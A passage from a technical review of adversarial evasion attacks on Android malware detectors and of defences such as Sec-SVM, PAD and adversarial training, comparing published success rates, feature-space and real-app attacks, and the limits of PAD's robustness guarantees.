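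They also submitted 100 apps to VirusTotal, a service that runs about 70 commercial scanners. The average share of scanners that flagged an app fell from 27% to 13%. A control that left the code untouched lowered it to 22%, so part of the drop came from scanners that recognise only exact copies.

### Why feature-space results err in both directions

Feature vectors that match no working app can make an evasion test overstate the threat. Nearly half of AdvDroidZero's successful evasions produced broken apps, even though the attack edits real apps. A test that never builds an app cannot detect this problem.

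A feature-space test can also understate the threat, because its budget hardly constrains a real attacker. In the re-test by Scano and colleagues, the repaired transplantation attack planned to change an average of 13.3 features per app against Sec-SVM, but the finished apps differed from the originals in 26.6. Against Drebin, it planned 5.0 changes and the finished apps had 20.7. Transplantation also added or changed more than 900 components per app and increased file size by 24%, about one megabyte, yet the apps still installed. A feature-space test with a budget of fifteen changes would have counted many of these apps as detected.

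Feature-space attacks and attacks on working apps can give the same result. Scano and colleagues compared the feature-space attack of Demontis and colleagues with DroidBreaker, which modifies apps. Both attacks were white-box, could add features and disguise existing ones, and were limited to 50 changes. Each evaded both detectors every time, with an average of 1.0 change against Drebin and 6.2 against Sec-SVM. Precise edits had few side effects, so evasion took as many changes in an app as in feature space. For these two linear detectors, the feature-space attack was a good guide to results on apps, provided the limit on changes was high enough. The 2025 competition has a separate track for modified apps, so entrants face both kinds of test.

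### Linear, tree and deep detectors under one attack

Scano and colleagues used a few detectors and a few hundred apps. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) attacked seven detectors, each with three feature lists, on the 224,965 Google Play apps that Herzog and colleagues also used. *REPLICANT* reports 379,680 attack evaluations. This total counts each attack on each detector in each repetition separately, so it is not the number of apps attacked. Of them, 352,800 compare ten black-box attacks, and the rest concern hardening and temporal drift.

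REPLICANT learns to evade detection by trial and error against a substitute detector, then applies what it learned to other detectors. It can change an app only by adding code from benign apps. It receives only the target's verdict, benign or malicious, and is limited to twenty queries per app. To measure how much the learning contributes, McFadden and colleagues also ran an attacker that chose its additions at random under the same rules. The table gives attack success rates when the substitute was the same type of detector as the target but was trained on different data.

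| Detector | Type | REPLICANT | Random additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | linear | 99.1% | 74.2% |
| Sec-SVM | linear | 98.2% | 54.3% |
| Random forest | votes of 101 decision trees | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| DeepDrebin | plain deep network | 96.5% | 57.9% |
| RAMDA | deep network on compressed features | 99.9% | 82.6% |
| HCC | deep network trained to group similar apps | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| DRMD | deep network trained by reward | 90.2% | 16.8% |

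No family of detectors withstood the learned attack, but they differed more against the random attacker. Sec-SVM's capped weights lowered the random attacker's success by twenty points compared with the ordinary SVM, so the cap helps against an attacker who does not know which features to change. REPLICANT's success averaged 78.8% across all combinations of substitute and target, and fell to 73.0% when the two differed in type, feature list and training year.

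These percentages cover only malware that all seven detectors caught before the attack. Even without an attack, the detectors missed 63.8% of the following year's malware on average, partly because two scanner alarms were enough for an app to count as malicious. When McFadden and colleagues required four alarms, the detectors missed 46.9%, and REPLICANT's average success rate rose to 94.1%.

McFadden and colleagues calculated success from the known effect of each piece of code on the feature vector. They rely on earlier work for the claim that the modified apps function, and do not report running them. Some of the pieces come from the transplantation research that Scano and colleagues re-tested. If REPLICANT's apps kept working as often as the repaired version's 32 in 50, the average success in the table would fall from 96.6% to about 62%. Side effects that the calculation missed could raise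 or lower that figure.

### What hardening recovered

The same study tested adversarial training with realistic additions. In each of fifteen rounds, McFadden and colleagues used full knowledge of a detector to attack it, added the evasive samples to its training data and retrained it. They ran this procedure separately with a white-box version of REPLICANT and with the attack of Pierazzi and colleagues, then tested every hardened detector against both attacks. The next table shows the white-box REPLICANT's success on malware from the two years after training, and the first month's F1 score without an attack.

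| Detector | Success after training on REPLICANT samples | Success after training on samples from Pierazzi and colleagues' attack | F1 before hardening | F1 after training on REPLICANT samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 9.8% | 99.9% | 81.7 | 73.7 |
| Sec-SVM | 8.9% | 48.4% | 78.7 | 60.8 |
| Random forest | 1.9% | 77.4% | 83.3 | 81.8 |
| DeepDrebin | 7.2% | 12.1% | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| RAMDA | 16.0% | 86.9% | 80.9 | 79.6 |
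| HCC | 18.2% | 25.7% | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| DRMD | 7.6% | 86.4% | 76.8 | 65.9 |

Training on REPLICANT samples made even the linear detectors hard to evade, but it lowered their performance on unmodified apps, and Sec-SVM lost almost 18 points of F1. The random forest and DeepDrebin lost little or nothing. This is plausibly because a linear detector can resist added features only by giving up the weights that treat features as benign evidence, whereas a tree or a network can learn that the same feature means something different when it appears with malicious ones.

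Training on the other attack's samples protected much less. That attack is deterministic and repeatedly uses a small set of additions, so McFadden and colleagues think the detectors learned to resist little beyond those. Training on McFadden and colleagues' own samples did not fully protect against other attacks either, as HCC still lost 51.2% of its detections to the attack of Pierazzi and colleagues. Testing against one attacker is a poor way to judge a defence, and Herzog and colleagues used five in their November 2026 comparison.

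The protection also depended on which code the attacker could add. In another experiment, the detectors trained against only half of the available pieces of code. REPLICANT succeeded on 8.7% of the malware when it used the same half, and on 91.3% when it could use the full set. This is the most serious limit on the hardening results, because a real attacker can always collect code from another benign app.

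Realistic samples are slow to make. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) tests whether edited feature vectors can replace them in training, using Windows malware, text and network traffic. A realistic malware sample took 45.3 seconds to make, and an edited vector took 0.002 seconds. Training on edited vectors protected the traffic detector well but did not protect the malware detector at all, however many vectors the team used. The edits changed the malware's features in different directions from the real attack, and by smaller amounts. The result may not carry over to Android, where Bostani and colleagues have tested realistic samples on linear and deep detectors.

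Updating a detector can undo its hardening. McFadden and colleagues retrained detectors every month on 400 newly labelled apps, which raised the F1 score over three years from 26.7 to 49.8, but an attacker with full knowledge still evaded them 98.2% of the time. Detectors adversarially trained before deployment and then given the same updates had an F1 score of 47.9, and the attacker succeeded 19.4% of the time. Adding fresh attacked samples to each update reduced the attacker's success rate to 0.6%, with an F1 score of 49.0. The attackers in this test were trained before deployment and did not adapt to the updated detectors, so a persistent attacker would probably succeed more often.

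## PAD: a deep network with a training guarantee, and the attack that tested it

Grosse and colleagues tried to harden a deep Android detector in 2016, ten years before McFadden and colleagues retrained theirs. Their preferred network, which later papers call DeepDrebin, has two hidden layers of 200 units and takes all 545,333 Drebin features as input. The attacker in their tests knew the network and could add up to 20 features to an app's manifest, which is a lot given that the average app has 48 features. *Adversarial examples for malware detection* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), the conference version of the study, reports that 63% of the malware evaded the network. The 2016 version also covers more than thirty other networks, against which the attack succeeded 35% to 84% of the time, with no clear link to network size.

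### Early attempts to harden deep networks

The network was easier to evade when it used fewer features. The attack succeeded up to 99% of the time against a network trained only on features from the manifest, the part of the app that the attacker could edit, compared with about 62% against the full network. With fewer features, each one has more influence on the decision, a problem that Sec-SVM addresses by limiting feature weights.

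Distillation trains a second network on the first network's probabilities instead of the yes/no labels. It had cut attack success rates on images to around 5%, but Grosse and colleagues still found rates of about 40% on malware, and the distilled networks missed more unaltered malware.

They also trained a network further on malware that their attack had altered. With 100 such samples, the attack success rate fell from 73% to 67%, but with 250 it rose to 79%. Elsewhere in the study, the rate for a network of the same design was 63% before retraining, so two training runs can differ by more than the 6 points gained here. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018) rebuilt the network to test a different remedy, a ban on negative weights. That idea leads to the monotone detectors of a later section.

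*PAD* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier work that trained networks on attacked samples. Networks trained against one attack did not withstand attacks that were missing from their training. A network trained against a mixture of attacks withstood many of them, but not the same mixture run for several rounds. Researchers didn't know how close the training attack came to the worst case, so they couldn't tell which other attacks a network would withstand. PAD, short for Principled Adversarial Malware Detection, is meant to make that worst case easier to find.

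### How PAD works

PAD uses the 10,000 most common Drebin features, excluding those an attacker can easily rename or hide, such as component names and network addresses. Two networks take these features as input.

PAD's malware network has two layers of 200 units, like DeepDrebin, but its units respond differently to negative sums. DeepDrebin's units cut off abruptly at zero, which puts a kink in the loss. PAD's units bend gradually, so the slope of the loss never jumps when a feature value changes slightly. The theorems require this property, called smoothness.

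The other network, the adversary detector, gives each feature vector $x$ a score $\psi(x)$ for how unusual it looks. It learns this from ordinary apps and from noisy copies of them in which at least half of the features, chosen at random, are switched on. The score is a convex function, shaped like a bowl with no separate dips where a search could get stuck. Li and colleagues make it convex by allowing only non-negative weights between the hidden layers.

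An app is suspicious if its score exceeds a threshold, which the team usually set so that 5% of the validation apps exceeded it. PAD reports malware whenever the malware network flags an app, whether or not the app is suspicious. If the network judges an app benign, PAD accepts that verdict unless the app is suspicious, in which case PAD gives no verdict and leaves the app for further analysis.

The adversary detector $\psi$ replaces the perturbation budget. An attacker may change any number of modifiable features, as long as the detector's score stays below the threshold. The score measures how far the altered app lies from ordinary apps in general, not from the original app, so the detector may miss a few changes that leave the feature vector looking ordinary.

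Training adjusts both networks together:

$$\min_{\theta,\vartheta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[F(\theta,x,y)+G(\vartheta,x)+\beta_1F(\theta,x',1)+\beta_2G(\vartheta,x')\big]$$

$$\text{with}\quad x'=\arg\max_{x'}\;\big[F(\theta,x',1)-\lambda\,\psi_\vartheta(x')\big]$$

$F$ is the malware network's loss, $G$ is the adversary detector's loss, and $\theta$ and $\vartheta$ are their parameters. The attacked version $x'$ should look benign to the malware network without looking unusual to the adversary detector, and $\lambda$ balances these two aims. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ weight the attacked samples in training. To find $x'$, training runs three gradient attacks side by side, each with its own measure of step size, and keeps the best result after every step. Li and colleagues call this a stepwise mixture of attacks.

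The search ignores side-effect features and allows fractional feature values, so it covers more changes than a real attacker can make. A detector that withstood the worst of these changes would therefore also withstand the apps a real attacker could produce. The argument holds only if the search finds the worst case, and the theorems concern how well it does that.

### What the theorems guarantee

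The malware network's loss can have many peaks, and a search that only climbs may stop at a low one. Subtracting a sufficiently curved bowl from this loss leaves a single peak, provided that the loss does not bend too sharply. Li and colleagues call the combined function $J = F-\lambda\psi$ and prove that, if $\lambda M > L_f$, the search satisfies

$$\frac{J(x^*)-J(x')}{J(x^*)-J(x)}\;\le\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac{T}{d}\cdot\frac{\lambda M-L_f}{\lambda L_g+L_f}\Big)$$

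Here $x$ is the original app, $x'$ is the version the search finds after $T$ steps, $x^*$ is the worst possible version and $d$ is the number of features. $M$ is the least curvature of the bowl in any direction, and $L_g$ and $L_f$ are the greatest curvatures of the bowl and the loss. The left side is the share of the possible increase that the search fails to achieve, and it shrinks as the search takes more steps.

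Another theorem covers the training of the malware network. As the number of training rounds $N$ grows, the slope of the average worst-case loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, down to a floor that depends on the error left by the search. When the slope is near zero, small adjustments to the network barely reduce this loss.

Neither theorem shows that any given app is safe. Training can converge on a network whose worst-case loss is still high, and a low average loss would still allow some apps to evade detection. The theorems give no certified radius for any app, although the paper calls PAD a "provable defense framework".

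The convergence guarantee is also weak for a network of this size. The fraction in the exponent cannot exceed 1, so with 10,000 features and 50 search steps (the number the team used to train a comparable defence), the right side is at least 0.995. The theorem therefore guarantees at most 0.5% of the possible increase, and guaranteeing half would take almost 7,000 steps even in the best case. The search may do much better in practice than the theorem guarantees.

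The tested network does not meet the theorem's condition either. Its adversary detector has two hidden layers of 200 units, so the score depends on only about 400 weighted sums of the 10,000 features. Any change that keeps those sums the same also keeps the slope of the score the same. If the attacker can alter more than about 400 features, such changes exist, so $M$ is zero and no value of $\lambda$ satisfies the condition.

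Li and colleagues measured the curvature of $J$ on 100 random apps from each of their two datasets. Most values were close to zero. Some were strongly negative, as a single peak requires, but they acknowledge that a few remained positive on one dataset. The theorems therefore motivate PAD's design, and the evidence for its robustness has to come from attacks.

### PAD's own tests

The experiments used two datasets, each split at random into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. One combined Drebin's 5,560 malicious apps with 42,333 newly collected benign ones. The other, Malscan, has 11,583 malicious and 11,613 benign apps from 2011 to 2018. Because the splits were random, the results don't account for temporal drift.

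PAD's accuracy on unaltered apps was at most 2.16 percentage points below that of the unprotected network, but false alarms rose much more:

| Dataset and detector | False positive rate | Missed malware | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, unprotected network | 0.45% | 3.64% | 99.18% | 96.45% |
| Drebin, PAD | 2.36% | 2.45% | 97.63% | 90.43% |
| Malscan, unprotected network | 2.73% | 1.87% | 97.70% | 97.73% |
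| Malscan, PAD | 8.58% | 0.42% | 95.54% | 95.75% |

These figures describe the malware network without the adversary detector's rejections. Arp and colleagues cited an average of 41 apps per phone. At PAD's false positive rate on Malscan, a phone with that many apps would show three or four false alarms. The comparison did not hold the false positive rate constant across detectors, which may account for part of PAD's advantage under attack.

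Li and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew both networks and had to evade both. Under each of 15 gradient-based attacks, PAD detected at least 83.45% of the Malscan malware and at least 88.73% of the Drebin malware. The unprotected network detected nothing under most of these attacks. The closest competitor, the network trained on a mixture of attacks, detected 47.07% of the malware on Malscan and 69.64% on Drebin when the attacker repeated the mixture five times.

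PAD did worse against an attack that uses only the detector's responses, not gradients, to make a malicious app's features resemble those of benign apps. With 30 benign apps to imitate, the attack cut PAD's detection rate to 74.27% on Drebin and 53.68% on Malscan. The paper's abstract says that PAD withstands 27 attacks with accuracies above 83.45%, but that count excludes the Malscan attacks with 10 and 30 benign apps to imitate.

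Making the attacked samples count ten times as much in training raised detection under the 30-model attack on Drebin to 85.27%, but cut the F1 score on unaltered apps from 90.43% to 78.06%. Ten extra rounds of training on this attack brought detection to 83.64% and also lowered performance on unaltered apps.

The team also built modified apps and submitted them to commercial scanners. PAD did about as well as Microsoft's scanner and better than those of McAfee, Symantec and Comodo, but worse than Avira and ESET-NOD32. The attacks targeted PAD's features, which gave the scanners an advantage. Of 100 Drebin apps, 80 ran in an automated test before modification and 65 to 68 passed it afterwards, so some of the apps that evaded detection would not have worked as malware.

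### The sigma-binary re-evaluation

*Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (May 2025) introduced sigma-binary, a white-box attack for yes/no features. The experiment used 3,104 malicious Malscan apps and the same eight defences that PAD's designers had compared, again with an attacker who knew every part of the defence.

The table compares its results with the highest success rate of any gradient attack in the earlier study. For defences with an adversary detector, every app the detector rejects counts as flagged. The false positive rates come from the 2025 study.

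| Defence | False positive rate | Best gradient attack, Li and colleagues | Sigma-binary, up to 10 changes | Up to 50 changes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected network | 3.13% | 100% | 94.75% | 100% | 100% |
| AT-rFGSM, trained against one gradient attack | 6.45% | 98.36% | 51.35% | 92.01% | 99.45% |
| AT-MaxMA, trained against a mixture of attacks | 9.61% | 52.93% | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% |
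| KDE, which compares activity in the last hidden layer with that of normal apps | 5.53% | 100% | 93.07% | 100% | 100% |
| DLA, which monitors activity in all layers | 4.28% | 100% | 91.20% | 100% | 100% |
| DNN+, with an extra output class for attacked apps | 6.22% | 100% | 97.45% | 100% | 100% |
| ICNN, PAD's adversary detector without adversarial training | 10.63% | 100% | 94.75% | 100% | 100% |
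| PAD | 10.43% | 16.55% | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% |

The four defences that add a detector to a network without hardening it had already failed in the earlier study, so the new attack mainly changes the conclusions about AT-MaxMA and PAD, which had seemed to offer real protection. Against PAD, it succeeded on 36.34% of the apps with ten or fewer changes and on 94.56% with no limit on changes. Half of the successful attacks on PAD needed 13 changes or fewer, compared with 4 for the unprotected network and 30 for AT-MaxMA.

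Adversarial training therefore made evasion harder, but PAD's more elaborate design did not make it even harder. AT-MaxMA was more robust than PAD at 10 and 50 changes, with a slightly lower false positive rate. With no limit on changes, PAD led by only two percentage points.

PAD still had a clear advantage when the attacker didn't know about the adversary detector. Only 3.32% of the malware escaped detection, compared with 61.37% for DNN+ and more than 90% for KDE, DLA and ICNN. PAD's adversary detector rejected 96.68% of the attacked apps, and its malware network caught none of the rest. This is consistent with PAD's training weights for Malscan, which made attacked samples count a hundred times less in the malware network's loss than in the adversary detector's.

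### Why both sets of numbers can be correct

A detection rate under one attack is an upper limit on the rate under the worst possible attack. The later result of 5.44% therefore lowers the limit set by PAD's 83.45% but does not contradict it.

Results in the earlier study already suggested that its gradient attacks were weak. Six of the 15 left PAD's detection rate on Malscan at 99.65%, the same as without an attack. The best gradient attack evaded PAD with only 16.55% of the malware, while the imitation attack with 30 models, which uses less information about the detector, did so with 46.32%. The best gradient attack therefore missed evasive feature vectors that existed for almost 30% of the apps.

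An attack can also look weak against one defence but not another. In Li and colleagues' tests, KDE detected 98.13% of the malware under one gradient attack and none under another that differed mainly in how it measured step size. The attacks that KDE withstood changed many features at once, which its detector can easily detect.

Yes/no features are part of the reason. A gradient is the slope of the loss at one point, so it predicts the effect of a very small change, but a yes/no feature can only switch between 0 and 1. In a linear detector, the slope is the same everywhere, so it predicts the effect of a full switch exactly. In a deep network, the slope can change, or even reverse, between 0 and 1. Checking every combination is infeasible, since there are about $3\times10^{33}$ ways to choose ten features out of 10,000.

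Gradient attacks often avoid the problem by searching among fractional values and rounding at the end. Suppose an attack evades the detector by raising 200 absent features to 0.3 each. Rounding sets them all back to 0 and restores the original app, which the detector still flags. Switching on a few of those features might have evaded it.

Attacks that look for the smallest total change are weakened most by rounding, because they stop just past the decision threshold and rounding easily pushes the app back across it. One such attack, Carlini and Wagner's CW, got only 36.82% of the malware past PAD after rounding, even with the conversion method of *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems*, which lost less in rounding than the usual methods did.

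Much of PAD's drop in robustness came from attacks that its designers had also used. The next table shows attack success rates against PAD on Malscan. PGD (projected gradient descent) is the step-by-step search that Mądry and colleagues used, and the table includes three versions that measure a step differently.

| Attack | Li and colleagues (2023) | Re-evaluation (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, l1 steps | 15.13% | 69.14% |
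| PGD, l2 steps | 4.10% | 79.90% |
| PGD, l-infinity steps | 0.55% | 75.52% |
| Imitation of benign apps | 46.32% with 30 models | 67.20% |
| Sigma-binary | not tested | 94.56% |

The 2023 attacks ran for 100 to 500 steps, while those in the re-evaluation ran for 10,000, with settings tuned to each defence. The success rate of the l2 attack alone rose from 4% to 80%, and the new attack added another 15 points. Part of the gap may be due to other differences between the studies. The two teams did not test identical models, since the unprotected network had a false positive rate of 2.73% in one study and 3.13% in the other, and they may not have allowed exactly the same changes.

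Sigma-binary edits feature vectors and produces no apps, so the 94.56% figure may overstate the threat from real malware. But the budget of ten changes is probably too small to represent a real attacker, given the side effects that Scano and colleagues measured. As of December 2026, neither PAD's designers nor any other team appears to have published a reply or a repeat of the sigma-binary test.

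## Rubik: adversarial training on linear and deep detectors side by side

Sec-SVM is linear and PAD is a deep network, but their designers tested them on different apps and against different attacks, so the results do not show how much the type of classifier matters. Bostani and colleagues studied this question in a paper released in December 2024 and revised in November 2025. They gave linear, tree and deep detectors the same adversarial training and varied the data, the feature list, the classifier and the training settings one at a time. They call their framework Rubik because changing one of these factors alters the effect of the others.

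### The experiment

The study used two collections of apps. DREBIN20, which is newer than the original Drebin collection, has 135,708 benign and 15,765 malicious apps from 2016 to 2018. APIGraph has 290,505 benign and 32,089 malicious apps from 2012 to 2018. The study used two thirds of each collection for training and the rest for testing.

Each detector used one of two lists of yes/no features. The first was the 10,000 most distinctive of about 1.5 million Drebin features, and any one app has very few of them. The second was the RAMDA detector's list of 379 features, which is much denser, meaning that an app has a larger share of them.

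The classifiers were a linear SVM, a decision tree of depth five and a plain deep network like the one Grosse and colleagues used. Bostani and colleagues built all three in the same software so that the same attacks could generate training samples for each.

The training samples came from four attacks. PGD and JSMA edit feature vectors without checking whether a working app could have them. The detector misjudges PGD's samples with high confidence, which rises with the number of permitted changes. JSMA's samples fool the detector less thoroughly, and allowing more changes makes little difference. The other two attacks, the white-box transplantation attack of Pierazzi and colleagues and EvadeDroid, a black-box attack that Bostani and Moonsamy had developed earlier, respect the constraints of real apps. These two also served as the test attacks. The budget ranged from 5 to 100 feature changes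 in most experiments and was the same in training and testing.

### Scores before and after training

A budget protects even an untrained detector, because some attacks run out of changes before they succeed. An earlier version of the study corrects for this with

$$R_{\text{AT}} = R_{\text{hardened}} - \big(R_{\text{plain, budget}} - R_{\text{plain, no limit}}\big)$$

where each $R$ is the share of attacked malware that a detector still flags. Suppose a plain detector flags 30% of the attacked apps when the attacker has a budget and 5% when there is none, and a hardened detector flags 60% under the same budget. The hardened detector's corrected score is 35%. A detector that gained nothing from training would score 5%, so the plain detector's result against an unlimited attack is the right starting point for comparison.

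The next table shows the results for the Drebin features on DREBIN20. The last two columns give corrected scores.

| Detector | Training samples | Budget | F1 without attack | Against transplantation | Against EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | unaltered apps only | – | 86.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| SVM | PGD | 100 | 72.6% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| SVM | JSMA | 100 | 82.5% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| SVM | transplantation | 100 | 85.1% | 9.7% | 1.2% |
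| SVM | EvadeDroid | 65 | 85.5% | 0.5% | 7.1% |
| Deep network | unaltered apps only | – | 88.9% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Deep network | PGD | 50 | 89.7% | 32.6% | 27.9% |
| Deep network | JSMA | 50 | 89.0% | 59.3% | 48.6% |
| Deep network | transplantation | 50 | 89.1% | 63.6% | 0.5% |
| Deep network | EvadeDroid | 80 | 90.4% | 0.0% | 17.7% |

With the RAMDA features, the same experiment gave these results:

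| Detector | Training samples | Budget | F1 without attack | Against transplantation | Against EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | unaltered apps only | – | 71.3% | 10.0% | 9.4% |
| SVM | PGD | 25 | 51.8% | 84.9% | 80.6% |
| SVM | JSMA | 25 | 54.6% | 45.4% | 83.1% |
| SVM | transplantation | 25 | 70.9% | 45.1% | 29.0% |
| SVM | EvadeDroid | 65 | 71.2% | 41.8% | 31.9% |
| Deep network | unaltered apps only | – | 82.8% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
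| Deep network | PGD | 90 | 81.5% | 53.6% | 58.2% |
| Deep network | JSMA | 90 | 81.3% | 55.6% | 61.7% |
| Deep network | transplantation | 90 | 82.6% | 71.0% | 31.6% |
| Deep network | EvadeDroid | 50 | 82.3% | 94.3% | 85.5% |

The revised version gives slightly lower scores because it apparently subtracts everything the plain detector achieves under the budget. For the RAMDA SVM trained on EvadeDroid samples, the score against transplantation is 31.7% instead of 41.8%. The Drebin scores differ by less than one point.

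The deep network kept its clean performance whichever adversarial samples it trained on. On the Drebin features, the SVM became much more robust only when trained on PGD samples, which lowered its F1 by 13.5 points. The other three kinds of sample lowered its F1 by less than four points but hardly made it more robust.

The SVM's high scores on the RAMDA features are less impressive than they look, because its F1 after PGD training was only 51.8%. A detector with that F1 that caught 90% of the malware in DREBIN20 would also flag about 18% of benign apps. A detector that flags so many benign apps will also flag a lot of attacked malware.

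The budgets also differ from row to row because Bostani and colleagues chose, for each detector, a budget at which the realistic attacks reached their highest success rates. The SVM and the deep network therefore cannot be compared exactly.

### Why the linear detector loses more

Bostani and colleagues attribute the difference to capacity, the range of decision rules that a model can represent. A linear detector gives each feature a single weight, which applies to every app with that feature. If an attacked app evades detection by adding feature A, which is common in benign apps, training makes A's weight less negative. This also raises the malware score of every benign app with A. When the next attacked apps add feature B instead, the correction for B, together with the pull of the benign apps, can undo the earlier correction for A. A deep network can keep the first correction while making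 the second, because A's effect on the score can depend on the app's other features.

The decision tree's results support the capacity explanation. The tree is nonlinear but small, with a depth of five, and it also lost clean performance. On the RAMDA features, PGD training with a budget of 75 cut its F1 from 79.5% to 63.8%.

The evidence that linear models forget earlier corrections is weaker, because the experiments compared finished detectors and did not follow individual attacked samples through training. The idea could be tested by minimising a linear model's worst-case loss directly. That loss has an exact formula, and minimising it is a convex problem that needs no attacked samples, so training would have no earlier samples to forget. If the SVM still lost as much clean performance, limited capacity would be the whole explanation. Bostani and colleagues did not run this comparison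 or test Sec-SVM.

### How many attacked samples, and how strong

Bostani and colleagues also varied the share of malware they attacked in each training round, from 10% to 100%. With PGD samples on the Drebin features, a larger share made the SVM more robust but lowered its clean performance. The deep network's clean performance did not change, and its robustness showed no clear trend. With JSMA samples, the deep network became more robust as the share grew and lost little or no clean performance.

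They conclude that training needs some minimum share of attacked samples, and that going far beyond it harms clean performance, especially in linear models. At 100%, if the attacked versions replace the originals, the detector trains on no unaltered malware, so clean performance would very likely suffer.

Training on stronger attacks did not reliably produce more robust detectors. In 137 of 240 comparisons on DREBIN20, the detector trained on JSMA samples withstood a realistic attack better than the one trained on PGD samples. The 240 comparisons seem to come from 120 pairs of detectors, each tested against both attacks. The SVM on the Drebin features was the main exception, because only strong attacks with large budgets moved its decision boundary much. Training with budgets of 100 to 800 changes brought little or no further benefit, and the deep network generally became less robust as the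 budget grew.

Bostani and colleagues infer from these results that finding the worst case during training matters less than researchers had thought, which challenges the idea behind PAD. But 137 of 240 is only 57%, and it measures resistance to two attacks with limited budgets. PAD's robustness fell sharply in the sigma-binary re-evaluation once the attacks ran longer. JSMA training could likewise match PGD training here and still fail against a better search.

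### Short and long feature lists

The third finding is that adversarial training works better on a dense, low-dimensional feature list. Of 20 deep networks trained on JSMA samples with different budgets, 12 scored above 50% against the transplantation attack with the Drebin features and 18 with the RAMDA features. The difference is largest for EvadeDroid samples, which gave the deep network a score of 94.3% against transplantation with the RAMDA features and nothing with the Drebin features.

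With only 379 features, an attacker has fewer combinations to exploit, so a given number of training samples covers a larger share of them. Grosse and colleagues found that a shorter feature list made evasion easier, but their short list held only features from the part of the app that the attacker could edit.

Comparing the two lists does not isolate the effect of length, because RAMDA's designers chose their features with robustness in mind, while the 10,000 Drebin features are those that best separate malware from benign apps. Shortening the Drebin list to 379 features would have tested length alone. The undefended network's F1 was also lower with the short list, at 82.8% compared with 88.9% for the Drebin features.

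### Feature overlap and smooth boundaries

A natural guess is that a robust detector has a smooth decision boundary, so that nearby feature vectors usually get the same verdict. Bostani and colleagues measured roughness by drawing random vectors within the budget of a training app and counting how often the verdict changed. They did this for detectors that had trained on PGD samples of the RAMDA features, and compared the result with robustness against the transplantation attack:

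| Detector | Roughness at budgets 50, 55 and 60 | Robustness at budgets 50, 55 and 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 0.82, 0.82, 0.84 | 55.7%, 58.6%, 57.8% |
| SVM | 0.26, 0.31, 0.26 | 74.6%, 76.0%, 77.6% |
| Decision tree | 0.16, 0.13, 0.17 | 58.1%, 18.8%, 49.2% |

The SVM was smoother and more robust than the deep network, which fits the guess that smoother detectors are more robust. But the tree was the smoothest of all, and its robustness collapsed at a budget of 55, where it was smoothest. Random vectors are also a poor guide to an attacker's choices, because a detector can give the same verdict on nearly all of them and still fail on the few an attacker would look for.

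According to Bostani and colleagues, it mattered more whether training and attack changed the same features. They counted how often each feature changed in training and in the attack, and plotted the two counts against each other. For the deep network with RAMDA features, the features changed in EvadeDroid samples were often the ones both test attacks later relied on, which fits the high scores of 94.3% and 85.5%. The features changed in JSMA samples also overlapped with those changed by both attacks.

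This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The plots cover four pairings of training and test attack on a single feature list, and the roughness table covers nine detectors. The overlap also gives a defender little help in advance, because using it requires knowing which features the attacker will change.

### Do training samples have to be working apps?

The findings are relevant to the dispute over whether edited feature vectors can replace realistic samples in training. Dyrmishi and colleagues had found, for Windows malware, that they could not. Their random forest detector caught 76.25% of the malware altered by a realistic attack. Retraining on 1,500 samples from the same attack raised this to 95.24%, while retraining on PGD samples raised it only to 76.83%.

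*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]* also includes adversarial training on Android apps. Bostani and colleagues cite it for the view that realistic samples improve robustness and preserve clean performance. On clean performance, they also cite *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* by Lucas, Pai and colleagues, which covers detectors that read a program's raw bytes.

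Bostani and colleagues agree about clean performance. In their tables, training on realistic samples never lowered the SVM's F1 by more than one point, whereas training on edited vectors lowered it by up to 20. They explain that edited vectors can lie in regions that belong to benign apps, where no real malware could be, and training then pushes the boundary into those regions for no benefit.

On robustness, their answer depends on the detector and the features:

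- With the RAMDA features, realistic samples worked best for the deep network, and EvadeDroid samples protected it against both test attacks. Transplantation samples, however, gave it only 31.6% against EvadeDroid, about half of what edited vectors achieved.
- With the Drebin features, the deep network did better on JSMA samples, which gave 59.3% and 48.6% against the two attacks. Transplantation samples gave 63.6% against the same attack and almost nothing against EvadeDroid.
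- The SVM gained more robustness from PGD samples on both lists, but lost so much clean performance that Bostani and colleagues consider the result useless in practice.

The disagreement with Dyrmishi and colleagues may come less from realism than from the size of the changes. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured how far each attack moved a sample, relative to the distance to the nearest benign program. The average was 0.02 for PGD and 42.26 for the realistic attack, so the PGD vectors barely moved. Those vectors also came from an attack on a separate neural network, since a random forest has no gradients. Bostani and colleagues allowed changes to as many as 100 features and attacked the detector they were training. They also dispute the conclusion of Dyrmishi and colleagues and of Lucas and colleagues that more attacked samples bring little benefit.

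### Errors in measuring robustness

Bostani and colleagues name four assumptions that can mislead an evaluation. One is that the hardened detector's robustness is enough to judge the training. Suppose training raises detector A's robustness under attack from 60% to 80% and detector B's from 10% to 70%. A ends up more robust, but training helped B far more. They recommend a relative measure that compares the gain with how much the undefended detector could have improved. This measure shows whether training worked, but someone choosing a detector to install still needs its absolute robustness at a known false positive rate.

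A black-box attack can evade a detector more often than a white-box one. The plain deep network with RAMDA features caught 8.3% of malware after the unlimited white-box transplantation attack, but only 0.6% after the black-box EvadeDroid. Most of the deep networks trained on PGD samples were also weaker against EvadeDroid. Knowing the model can't hurt an attacker, who could always ignore that knowledge, but the two attacks also differ in which changes they can make to an app and how they search for them. Bostani and colleagues recommend testing against both kinds of attacker.

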